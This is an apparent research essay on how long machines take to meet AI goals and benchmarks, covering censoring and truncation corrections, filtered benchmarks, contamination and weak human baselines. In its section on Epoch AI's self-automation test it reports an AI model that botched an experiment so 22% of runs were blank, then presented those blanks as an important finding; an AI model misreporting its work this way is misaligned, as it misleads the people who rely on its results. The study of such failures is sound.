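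Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold. They wrote formal proofs, but people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while students had four and a half hours per session. In July 2025, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold. Stanford HAI notes that it worked in natural language from start to finish and kept to the time limit. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35.

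Neither of those systems satisfied the 2019 rules, since both were closed and wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Other systems met different parts of the challenge on the same six problems. The company Harmonic announced gold-level proofs in Lean that July, but its system was closed. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that had reached gold level, but in natural language. So the six years in the table is the time it took to meet a looser goal than the one the researchers set.

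In July 2026, a year after machines first reached gold, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced full marks on that year's problems. Full marks are a harder goal than gold, and only seven of the 666 students achieved them.

### Goals that machines have not met

MMMU, which came out in the same month as GPQA, has college-level questions that depend on diagrams, charts and other images. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2%, according to Stanford HAI, 0.4 points below the best human expert. By then MMMU had gone unbeaten for 26 months, already twice the 13 months that GPQA lasted. A newer model may well have closed that small gap since.

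Humanity's Last Exam has had one of the fastest rises in scores of any unmet goal. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected its questions from specialists around the world. The best model scored 8% in early 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 74.2% with tools such as web search. Anthropic released that model on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

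The two scores are not quite comparable, because the early models had no tools. In R&D World's table, tools add between 5 and 11 points to each model's score. Without them, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% in June 2026, so a fair comparison is 8% to 59% in about 17 months, which is still a large gain. The test's creators had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score Stanford HAI gives for that year is 38.3%.

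A score of 90% may not be possible. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that published evidence contradicts about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology. Artificial Analysis has also moved the original exam to its legacy list and now uses HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions. If the original drops out of use, nobody will record when machines met the goal.

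The Remote Labor Index is much closer to ordinary work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers were paid to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges count the AI's work as a success if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%. Anthropic gives 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, so most of a year's gain came with Fable 5.2.

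The 90% threshold is probably too strict for this goal. If two equally skilled freelancers did the same job, each would match or beat the other at least half the time, so machines as good as freelancers could score not far above 50%. Machines scored 41.3%, which is still below that level but closer to it than to 90%.

Clock reading is an odd item on the list because most people find it easy. ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 clock faces. People read 90.1% of the valid clocks correctly, while the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4, read 50.6% correctly. The median error on wrong answers was three minutes for people and between one and three hours for models. In another experiment that Stanford HAI describes, researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thin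 hands. Confusing the hour and minute hands also made them worse at judging which way the hands pointed.

These clock scores are old given how quickly AI is improving in 2026. ClockBench's best score roughly quadrupled in its first six months, and ARC-AGI-3's rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about the same time. Machines may have learned to read clocks since March. Without recent scores, readers can easily assume that machines still fail at a goal they have already met.

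AI is further behind on physical tasks. Stanford HAI reports that robots complete only 12% of household tasks, although they succeed on 89.4% of a simpler set of simulated tasks.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. Anson Ho, one of its researchers, ran the first test in February 2026, and the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger attempt in October. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), that attempt covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. For each task, Epoch AI listed what it would require from an employee. An AI that met every requirement could take over the task.

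The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blank results as an important finding about the models' abilities. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

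*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched the standard of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop after their first attempt.

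An average of 82% can still mean few successes, since a task counts only if the AI gets everything right. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the AI has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently. It would meet all ten only 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would do so about 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, but a modest rise in the average could still produce many more successes at once.

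The way Epoch AI chose the tasks also helps explain why no model passed any of them. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the organisation keeps dropping tasks once machines can do them, the test will always consist of tasks that machines fail. It would be fairer to say that machines had met one of Epoch AI's goals and none of the rest.

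### The share met within one, two and three years

To keep the cohorts comparable, the next table counts a goal in the one-year column only if it was at least a year old by 5 December 2026. The two-year and three-year columns follow the same rule. The table omits ClockBench entirely, and MMMU from the three-year column, because their latest scores are too old to show whether the goals were met in time.

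| Year posed | Met within one year | Met within two years | Met within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 2020 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 2021 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 2023 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| 2024 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | too recent |
| 2025 | 0 of 4 | too recent | too recent |
| 2026 | too recent | too recent | too recent |

The first column shows that machines met none of the 13 eligible goals within a year, which is surprising given the talk of tests that last only months. The only goal they certainly met that fast, ARC-AGI-3, is excluded because it is less than a year old. Counting it now would bias the result toward fast goals, because no goal set in 2026 could yet have taken more than a year to meet.

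Machines met none of the eligible goals within a year, but that result depends on the exact thresholds. They reached the level of OpenAI's own experts on GPQA in ten months. Scores were 0.4 points short of the goal on ARC-AGI-2 near its first anniversary, and about two points short on FrontierMath Tier 4. With slightly lower thresholds, machines would have met three of the nine eligible goals from 2023 to 2025 within a year, but none of the four earlier ones.

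Machines met none of the four goals from 2019 to 2021 within two years, but met four of the five from 2023 and 2024 (see the two-year column). If those four successes had fallen at random among the nine goals, the chance of all four being in the newer group would be 5 in 126, or about 4%. That is decent evidence of a change for such a short list, but it depends on the threshold chosen for MATH. If the threshold is the student's 40% instead of the medallist's 90%, one of the older goals also counts as met within two years, and the chance of a split favouring the newer goals at least this much rises to 17%.

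It is less clear whether intervals kept falling after 2023. Machines met the four goals from 2023 and 2024 in 13 to 23 months. They met two of the goals from 2025 in about 14 or 15 months, but Humanity's Last Exam remains unmet after 21 months and the Remote Labor Index after more than 12. Apart from ARC-AGI-3, the intervals in the list fell from 3–6 years to 1–2 years and then stayed about the same.

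## Would intervals look shorter even if nothing had changed?

A goal posed three years ago and already met cannot have taken more than three years. Whatever the hazard, then, the most recently posed goals on any list of met goals will all have short intervals. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast episode, one speaker says that most benchmarks now saturate within months and that really good ones might last a year or two. Working out what a list of goals would look like if the hazard had never changed helps us judge how much of that impression is real.

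### Unmet goals and missing goals

*Censoring* occurs when a goal is still unmet at the end of the data, so we know only a minimum for its interval. For example, machines had not met MMMU after 26 months. *Truncation* occurs when goals are missing from the data because of how long they took, as in a list that includes only met goals.

Whether data are censored or truncated depends on how cases enter them. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains this for outbreaks. If researchers record people at infection and then wait for symptoms, anyone still without symptoms is censored. If they record people only once symptoms appear, anyone still without symptoms is absent, and the data are truncated. Likewise, recording AI goals as people pose them produces censored data, while looking back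 over famous successes produces truncated data.

Truncation can make intervals appear to shorten over time even when nothing has changed. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of people who fell ill with COVID-19 and died by 5 April 2020. Those whose symptoms began on 20 March must have died in less than 16 days, and those whose symptoms began on 31 March in less than 5. The later group will have a shorter average survival time even if the disease is the same.

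Charniga and colleagues report that in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the uncorrected average delay can be up to 50% too low. They cite an estimate from early 2020 of the average time from infection to symptoms, which rose from 3.49 days to 4.69 days after correction.

### How a constant hazard produces a decline

Suppose every AI goal has a hazard of 5% a year. The true mean interval is 1/h, or 20 years. Now take a cohort posed T years ago and average only the goals that machines have already met. Intervals follow the curve h·e^(−ht), but the average includes only those shorter than T:

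mean among met goals = 1/h − T·e^(−hT) / (1 − e^(−hT))

The first term is the true mean, and the second is how much leaving out the long intervals lowers it. For a cohort ten years old, e^(−0.5) is 0.607, so the second term is 6.07 / 0.393, or 15.4 years. That leaves a mean of 4.6 years.

| Age of cohort | Mean interval among met goals | Share of goals met |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 16.9 years | 95% |
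| 10 years | 4.6 years | 39% |
| 3 years | 1.5 years | 14% |

The average interval falls from 17 years to a year and a half across these three cohorts, but the comparison is misleading because it includes only goals that have been met. In the youngest cohort, 86% of the goals are still unmet, as the last column shows.

The mean is also a poor way to detect a real change. If the hazard in the three-year-old cohort were ten times as high, 50% instead of 5%, the mean among its met goals would fall only from 1.5 years to 1.1, because no interval could exceed three years in either case. The share of goals met would rise from 14% to 78%.

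*Tricked by Truncation*, a study of how quickly customers adopt new products, finds the same flattening. Leaving out everyone who has not yet adopted a product tends to shrink the apparent effect of customers' fixed traits. It also makes the hazard appear to rise with time. In the ten-year-old cohort above, machines met 12% of the listed goals in the first year, and in the tenth year they met all the listed goals that remained. The hazard was 5% throughout, but a reader of that list could easily conclude that long-standing goals are about to be met.

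### When people pose more goals every year

The calculation so far treats each cohort separately. If people set more goals each year, as they have with benchmarks, a list that pools all cohorts will also contain a growing number of recent goals.

Say the number grows at rate a. For machines to have met a goal after t years, somebody must have posed it at least t years ago, and the number of goals posed by then is smaller than today's total by a factor of e^(−at). The chance that a goal takes about t years is proportional to e^(−ht). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(h+a)t), which is the original curve with h + a in place of h. So:

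mean among met goals = 1 / (h + a)

With a hazard of 5% and growth of 2% a year, the mean is about 14 years. With the same hazard and growth of 20%, it is 4 years. The share met, h / (h + a), again reflects the faster growth, falling from 71% to 20%.

Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, derive the same weighting for tracing infections backwards. In a growing epidemic, most of the people who could have infected a new patient caught the disease recently, so short gaps between infections are over-represented. The growth rate adds to the rate at which the curve falls, as it does here.

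The formula assumes that the growth rate has always been the same. If growth had instead jumped from 2% to 20% in 2012 while the hazard stayed at 5%, the mean interval for goals met in 2026 would be about six years, down from 14 in 2012 and still falling toward 4. Intervals would have more than halved with no improvement in machines' chances of meeting any particular goal.

The ages of *unmet* goals are ambiguous for the same reason. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) covers 52 benchmarks on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported results by August 2025. On 27 of them, models from at least one of the companies had scored 80% or more. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024, which Deveci and Ataman take as a sign of rapid saturation.

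But unmet goals also follow the curve e^(−(h+a)t), so their ages depend only on the sum of the hazard and the growth rate. A sum of 1.4 fits well, since it predicts that 61% of unmet goals would be less than eight months old and 90% less than twenty months. The hazard could be 1, with growth of 0.4, or it could be 0.05, with growth of 1.35. (These are continuous rates, so a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of being met within a year.)

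The share of benchmarks met would be 71% with the high hazard and 4% with the low one, so it can distinguish the two cases. The actual share was 52%, which implies a hazard of about 0.7, or roughly an even chance each year. Deveci and Ataman's conclusion is therefore probably right for these benchmarks, though the ages alone don't establish it. The figure is probably too high for AI goals in general, because companies choose which results to report.

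### The quick goals that people forgot

By contrast, the old goals that people still remember are disproportionately ones that took a long time to meet. People had little time to talk about a goal that machines met within a year or two, whereas chess had decades to become famous. Histories of mathematical conjectures similarly underrepresent those that were settled quickly.

Some benchmarks are still forgotten. Deveci and Ataman found that once a company's models score highly on a benchmark, the company tends to use it less or drop it in later reports. Those benchmarks are also the most likely to be missing from the sample that Akhtar and colleagues drew from company reports.

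Medical researchers call this length bias. A survey of people living with dementia will miss those who died soon after their symptoms began, so the people it finds have unusually long survival times. *A reevaluation of the duration of survival after the onset of dementia* used data on 821 Canadians to measure the effect. Correcting for it lowered the estimated median survival from 6.6 years to 3.3 years.

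The effect could be similar for AI goals. Suppose people had posed goals at a steady rate since 1950, each unmet goal had a 5% chance of being met every year, and somebody in 1990 listed all the goals still unmet. The list would leave out the 57% of goals that machines had already met. The goals on it would have waited about 14 years on average and would wait another 20. Their average time from setting to meeting would therefore be about 34 years, compared with 20 for all goals.

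Forgetting and truncation both exaggerate the contrast between the two periods, because forgetting makes old intervals look too long and truncation makes recent ones look too short. Truncation is easier to correct, because anyone can still look up which recent goals machines have not yet met. Nobody can correct for an old goal that left no record, so the best evidence about early goals comes from lists made at the time.

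### Correcting a small data set

The ten goals below are invented. Every date is 1 January, and the data end on 1 January 2026.

| Goal | Posed | Met | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1980 | 1983 | 3 years |
| B | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years |
| C | 1990 | 2008 | 18 years |
| D | 1994 | 2016 | 22 years |
| E | 2000 | unmet | over 26 years |
| F | 2013 | 2016 | 3 years |
| G | 2012 | unmet | over 14 years |
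| H | 2012 | unmet | over 14 years |
| I | 2014 | 2021 | 7 years |
| J | 2022 | unmet | over 4 years |

The goals that were met took an average of 13 years in the older cohort (A to E) and 5 years in the newer one (F to J), which looks like a large speed-up.

A *Kaplan–Meier curve* shows the percentage of a cohort's goals that remain unmet over time, and includes each unmet goal for as long as there are data on it. The curve starts at 100%. Each time machines meet a goal, the method multiplies the current percentage by the fraction of goals under observation that remain unmet. A censored goal leaves the count when its data end, but does not count as met.

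In the older cohort, machines meet one of five goals after three years and one of the remaining four after nine years. The share still unmet at ten years is 4/5 × 3/4, or 60%. In the newer cohort, machines meet F after three years, which leaves four goals. The data for J end after four years, so only three goals are under observation when machines meet I in year seven. The share still unmet at ten years is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. The share met within ten years is therefore 40% for the older goals and about 47% for the newer ones, which is almost no difference.

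A simpler method is to compare the share of goals met within a fixed window, as in the earlier table of goals posed since 2019. A ten-year window excludes J, which is too recent, so the shares are two of five for the older cohort and two of four for the newer one. This method ignores the four years of information about J, but anyone can do it by hand.

*New cases of dementia are rising in elderly populations in Wales, UK* uses a fixed window to compare survival across years of diagnosis. It includes only people who were diagnosed at least ten years before the data ended and who died within ten years of diagnosis. Every cohort therefore has the same limit, but the average time to death among these people is less sensitive to changes in survival than the share who died within the window. For AI goals with a ten-year window, raising the annual hazard of being met from 5% to 20% would cut the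 mean interval among met goals only from 4.6 years to 3.4, while the share met would rise from 39% to 86%.

The remaining method divides the number of goals met by the *goal-years* at risk, which are the years each goal stayed unmet, added up across all goals. Medical researchers use the same method with people. *Residual risk of HIV, HBV, and HCV transmission through blood transfusion*, a study of blood donors in Benin, divides the number of new infections among repeat donors by the total years between their first and last donations.

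For the invented goals, the calculation is:

| Period | Goal-years at risk | Goals met | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | 3 + 9 + 18 + 18 + 12 = 60 | 3 (A, B, C) | 5% a year |
| From 2012 | 4 + 14 + 3 + 14 + 14 + 7 + 4 = 60 | 3 (D, F, I) | 5% a year |

Goals D and E contribute to both rows, because people set them before 2012 and they were still unmet that year. The method can therefore detect a change that affected all open goals from 2012 on, whenever they were set. But if goals differ in difficulty, the older ones still unmet in 2012 are mostly hard, which can hide a real speed-up.

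The apparent drop from 13 years to 5 came entirely from leaving out the unmet goals. But equal hazards in such a small data set don't prove that nothing changed. With three met goals in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the change in hazard runs from a sevenfold fall to a sevenfold rise.

### When only the met goals are known

Unmet goals often go unrecorded. Seaman and colleagues describe a version of the Kaplan–Meier method for this situation. It works backwards from the longest interval, and at each step it uses only goals set long enough ago for an interval of that length to have been observed.

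Goals A, B, C and D in the example were set long enough ago for a 22-year interval to be observed. Three of these four took less than 22 years, and two of those three, A and B, took less than 18. Goals F and I were set long enough ago for a nine-year interval to be observed, so we now count them with A and B. Three of these four took less than nine years. The estimated share of intervals under nine years is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 37.5%. A raw count of the six met goals would give 50%.

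This reduces the excess of short intervals, but researchers still cannot estimate the hazard from it. Seaman and colleagues show that truncated data determine the distribution only among intervals up to the longest that the data could contain. The same six goals could appear in the data whether machines meet every goal within that time or only one in a thousand. To tell which is true, a researcher would have to assume a shape for the whole distribution or find out how many goals are missing.

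Overcorrection is also possible. Charniga and colleagues warn against adjusting for truncation and growth at the same time, because the two adjustments overlap and can make the estimated average delay too long. They recommend following each cohort forwards from its start and correcting only for truncation. For AI goals, that means listing the goals people posed in each period, including those still unmet, without adjusting for growth in their number.

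### Which patterns survive

After these corrections, a rise in the share of goals met within a fixed window is still evidence that goals are being met faster, provided the list includes unmet goals. So is a rise in the number of goals met per goal-year, or a Kaplan–Meier curve that drops faster for newer cohorts. A falling average interval among met goals no longer counts as evidence, and neither does the observation that most unmet benchmarks are new.

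By this standard, the 16 real goals posed since 2019 show some sign of a change. Machines met all four goals posed from 2019 to 2021 in a total of about 17.8 goal-years, or 22 per 100 goal-years. They have met seven of the twelve posed since late 2023 in about 14.6 goal-years, or 48 per 100. If the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a rise at least this large about one time in six. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of shares met within two years, partly because this method ignores how old each goal was when machines met it.

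The larger doubt is that the list, which was compiled with hindsight, may leave out goals that were not met. At a hazard of 5% a year, seven goals would take 140 goal-years to meet. The list would have to be missing about 125 goal-years of unmet goals, or more than 60 goals even if each had been open for two years. It seems unlikely that so many equally well-known goals from 2023 onwards have escaped notice, so a constant hazard of 5% looks very unlikely for goals of this kind.

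Missing goals could much more easily explain the rise from 22 to 48. Adding about eight, each unmet for two years, would bring the recent rate down to the older one. But the older rate may also be too high, because a list made in hindsight is likely to have missed goals from 2019 to 2021 that machines never met.

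## Are newer goals set closer to what machines can already do?

Suppose machines really do meet recent goals sooner. AI may be improving faster, or people may now set goals that are closer to what machines can already do. The *gap* is how far beyond current systems a goal lies on the day someone poses it. The *speed* is how fast the best systems advance on a fixed scale of difficulty. Together they give the interval:

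interval = gap / speed

In a hypothetical example, an older goal lies 30 units beyond the best system of its day, and systems gain 3 units a year, so machines need 10 years to meet it. A newer goal lies 15 units beyond the best system, and systems now gain 15 units a year, so machines need one year. The newer goal takes a tenth of the time because systems improve five times as fast and the gap is half as large.

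The intervals alone aren't enough to work out this split. A gap of 3 units at the old speed of 3 a year would also take one year to close, and the whole tenfold drop would then come from setting easier goals. The split matters to forecasters because faster progress shortens the wait for every unmet goal, including those set decades ago, while a smaller gap shortens it only for the new ones.

### From human feats to datasets

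People chose many early AI goals, such as beating the world chess champion, because they were impressive feats for humans, regardless of how close existing programs were to achieving them. Chess programs had existed for about four decades when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Most of the well-known goals since 2012 come from benchmarks, whose builders have good reasons to set goals close to what machines can already do. If every system scores zero, a test can't show which system is better or whether a new method helps. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. The upper limit keeps the test from being too easy, but the lower limit excludes goals as far out of reach as world-class chess was in the 1950s.

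The cost of building tests also matters. *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an argument that researchers in 2016 thought language models too weak for economically useful work. They may therefore have deliberately built simple tests as cheap substitutes for real tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes how reasoning tests came to rely on text-only problems that take a human expert several hours and have easily graded answers. This format suits language models. When Epoch AI's staff instead laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each one, the top models scored only about 40%.

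The human standard also changed. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, note that Deep Blue had to beat the best chess player in the world, while language benchmarks often compare programs with crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. On six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, the human score comes from majority votes among five such workers. If the goal in chess had been to beat ordinary club players, programs would have met it long before Deep Blue's win in 1997.

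Of the goals posed since 2019, the Olympiad gold medal most resembles the old feats. It took six years to meet, longer than any other goal in this group that has been met. One example proves little, but a goal set further beyond what machines can already do would take longer to meet.

There is also a limit to how hard a benchmark with known answers can be. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that hard questions need writers who work near the frontier of human ability and can tell which problems will stay difficult for machines. As machines approach that frontier, fewer people can write such questions, and the largest possible gap between a new benchmark and what machines can already do shrinks. Epoch AI gets around this limit by setting mathematics problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions a computer can check.

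### Attempts to make goals harder

Other changes widen the gap. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, suggests a "-200%" rule. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* explains this as writing questions so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero.

A more common method is to throw out questions that current models can answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used it to build *Humanity's Last Exam*. Contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. They accepted a multiple-choice question only if the models on average did worse than random guessing. They logged over 70,000 attempts and found about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Expert reviewers then helped to cut these to the final 2,500.

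On Dynabench, the filtering happens while people write. Someone types a question, sees the model's answer at once, and tries again if the model was right. When a question fools the model, other people check that its answer is correct. Researchers can then train a stronger model, partly on those questions, and start another round. Kiela and colleagues report that in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts, so questions that could fool it were getting harder to write.

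Mistakes in a benchmark's official answers can also lengthen intervals. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that found 16 of the official answers wrong or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%, below the 90% threshold in the earlier table.

### Why filtering may leave a small gap

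Removing questions that a current model answers correctly lowers a benchmark's starting score, but it doesn't necessarily put the goal much further away. The blogger shash42 gives an extreme case in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* A model answers 70% of the candidate questions correctly, and the benchmark's makers keep only the 30% it got wrong. That model scores 0% at release, but if its mistakes were pure bad luck, an equally good new model would score 70%.

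As shash42 says, real mistakes are not pure luck, so a mixed case is more realistic. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, of which the model always gets 600 right, always gets 200 wrong, and answers the other 200 correctly half the time. On one attempt, it gets 300 wrong: the 200 it always misses and 100 it misses by chance. If these 300 become the benchmark and the same model tries again, it will get about 50 right, raising its score from zero to 17% without any improvement in the model.

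Luck seems to have been a minor factor for Humanity's Last Exam. The models tested at launch scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, and Phan and colleagues attribute their non-zero scores partly to inconsistent guessing. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Most of the questions that got through the filter must have been beyond those models, although the scores can't show how far beyond.

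Questions written to fool a model may be only slightly too hard for it, because the writer changes each question until the model fails and then stops. A slightly better model could therefore answer them. Kiela and colleagues say that questions collected this way appear to lie closer to a model's "decision boundaries", the points at which a small change in the question changes the model's answer.

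The questions may also exploit the weaknesses of one model. The first round of Adversarial NLI used a single language model as the opponent. A different model might avoid many of its mistakes without being better overall. To reduce this problem, Dynabench's fourth round used two models with different designs.

Filtered goals can still be hard. Even GPT-3, a new and much larger model at the time, did barely better than guessing on Adversarial NLI. But when models start at 5% on both a filtered test and an unfiltered one, the filtered goal is probably closer, and the difference can be large.

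### When a new benchmark restarts the clock

Researchers have worked since at least the 1970s on programs that answer questions about a text. If someone had set human-level reading comprehension as a goal then, the interval to January 2018 would be about 40 years. Measured from the release of SQuAD 1.1 in 2016, the interval is a year and a half.

SQuAD also narrowed the task. Each question came with a Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer was always a stretch of text in that paragraph, so a system only had to find where the answer began and ended. In 2018, SQuAD 2.0 set a new goal by adding questions that the paragraph didn't answer. Researchers later set another by using the original format to collect questions that fooled the new systems. Machines were already above the human score on SQuAD 1.1, but Kiela and colleagues found them still far below people on the questions collected this way.

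The same thing happened with the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers had set by 2006 under the name "recognising textual entailment". *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) treats three later datasets, SNLI, MNLI and Adversarial NLI, as versions of this task. SuperGLUE includes another version. Counting each benchmark as a separate goal would give several short intervals between setting and meeting a goal, instead of one long interval for the ability they all test.

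Replacing one distant goal with a series of nearer ones can shorten the time between setting and meeting each goal, even if machines improve at a constant rate. If an ability is 40 units away and systems gain one unit a year, a single goal takes 40 years to meet. If researchers instead release a new test every ten years, each 10 units beyond current systems, there will be four intervals of ten years. With tests only 2 units ahead, released every two years, there will be twenty intervals of two years. Machines reach the same ability on the same date in all three cases.

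It can be reasonable to restart the count from the release of a harder benchmark, because that benchmark may be a new goal. Meeting it within a year is then an achievement.

### Flawed human scores

If the threshold is a human score that is too low, machines will meet the goal too early. Declerck and colleagues found several reasons to think this happened with SuperGLUE and SQuAD.

On most SuperGLUE tasks, machines took the full test, while people answered only a sample of it, often 100 questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people scored 89.0% on a sample of that size, and the five leading systems scored between 90.5% and 92.4% on the whole test. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the machines' lead on BoolQ could be due to chance.

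For SQuAD 1.1, the researchers measured human performance by comparing one person's answer to each question with other people's answers. This lowers the human score when two people sensibly highlight slightly different words. Pay may also have affected human scores, since the workers who provided the human answers for one SuperGLUE task earned an average of $3.60 an hour.

Some of the official answers are wrong. One SuperGLUE question asks which factors change the motion of a moving object, and the answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful person will lose a mark here, but a machine trained on thousands of similar examples may gain it by picking up patterns in how the key was put together, without understanding physics any better.

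Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence for claims of superhuman language understanding, though they add that their work doesn't show people were still better. Their criticism probably has only a limited effect on estimates of when goals were met. By 2023 the best systems led the human score by 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0, counting only exact matches. Even if the true human score on SQuAD 1.1 was five points higher, machines still passed it, only later than recorded.

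### Shortcuts and leaked answers

Machines can also reach a benchmark's threshold in a way its makers did not intend. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, the test with college-level questions about images. According to shash42, a system can answer at least half of it correctly without seeing the images. In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options are often artificial, and the right one can stand out because it looks different. The time between setting and meeting a goal therefore depends on how far machines are from the easiest way of scoring well, which may be much closer than the ability the benchmark is named for.

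*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Declerck and colleagues cite the language model BART, which took a general knowledge test that included questions from its training examples. It got 76% of those questions right, but less than 2% of the ones where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. A date of success based on questions the system had already seen would be meaningless.

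Milder contamination moves the date earlier by the number of points it adds divided by the number of points that scores gain in a year. The best score on MMLU rose from 43.9% to 90.0% in a little over three years, or about 14 points a year. If contamination had added eight points, machines would appear to have met the goal about seven months early. On FrontierMath Tier 4, where scores rose by about 75 points a year, the same eight points would move the date by less than six weeks.

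Contamination probably shortens recent intervals more than old ones. Today's language models learn from much of the public internet, including many benchmarks, while a speech recogniser in the 1990s learned from a limited set of recordings that its builders chose. Deveci and Ataman observe that scores often fall when a harder benchmark appears in the same field, which they say could be due to either the added difficulty or contamination of the earlier benchmark.

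Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect whether a model has trained on the software projects in the benchmark, which lets models reach a target score earlier. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's tests reject working solutions, which delays reaching it.

### When machines have mastered the task

Akhtar and colleagues argue that, despite these problems, scores near a benchmark's maximum can mean that machines have mastered the task, if the benchmark is a valid measure of a clearly defined ability.

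The best way to check for contamination is with new questions. Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, by writing a new test called GSM1k in the same style and at the same difficulty. In Ghosh's summary, the worst-affected model families scored up to about eight points lower on the new test. They tended to be the models most likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the set. But the scores of the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, fell very little. Since the leading models are usually the first to meet a goal, contamination can't have moved the date for GSM8K by much.

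The Mathematical Olympiad is even stronger evidence, because its organisers choose new problems every year. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. Neither leaked answers nor a weak human standard can explain a gold medal under those conditions.

Wei says in *Successful language model evals* that language models became good at summarising and translating faster than researchers could develop good tests for those tasks. Because the record doesn't clearly show how long machines took to meet these goals, a list of benchmarks may miss some of the fastest successes.

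### Comparing goals with equal gaps

To find out how much of the change comes from speed, researchers would need to compare old and new goals that started with the same gap, which is easiest to do by matching starting scores. Of the goals listed earlier that began with a benchmark score, six date from 2025 or 2026, and the best systems started at 13% or lower on all of them. Only two of the eight from 2019 to 2024 started that low. This counts against the idea that shrinking gaps explain the recent record, at least since 2019, because machines met some of the newer goals in about a year despite the lower starting scores. Filtering weakens this evidence, since it lowers starting scores more than it raises difficulty.

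Starting scores have another weakness, which a model from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, makes clear. They put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that an AI model with capability C has this expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the score is 50%. The slope α depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and scores shoot up once systems reach that level. If s is the starting score and p the threshold, both written as fractions, rearranging the formula gives the gap:

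gap = [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(s / (1 − s))] / α

For a goal that starts at 10% and has a threshold of 90%, the top of this fraction is 4.4. The gap is 4.4 units if α is 1 and 1.1 units if α is 4. At the same speed, machines would take four times as long to meet the goal with the lower α, although both goals started at 10%.

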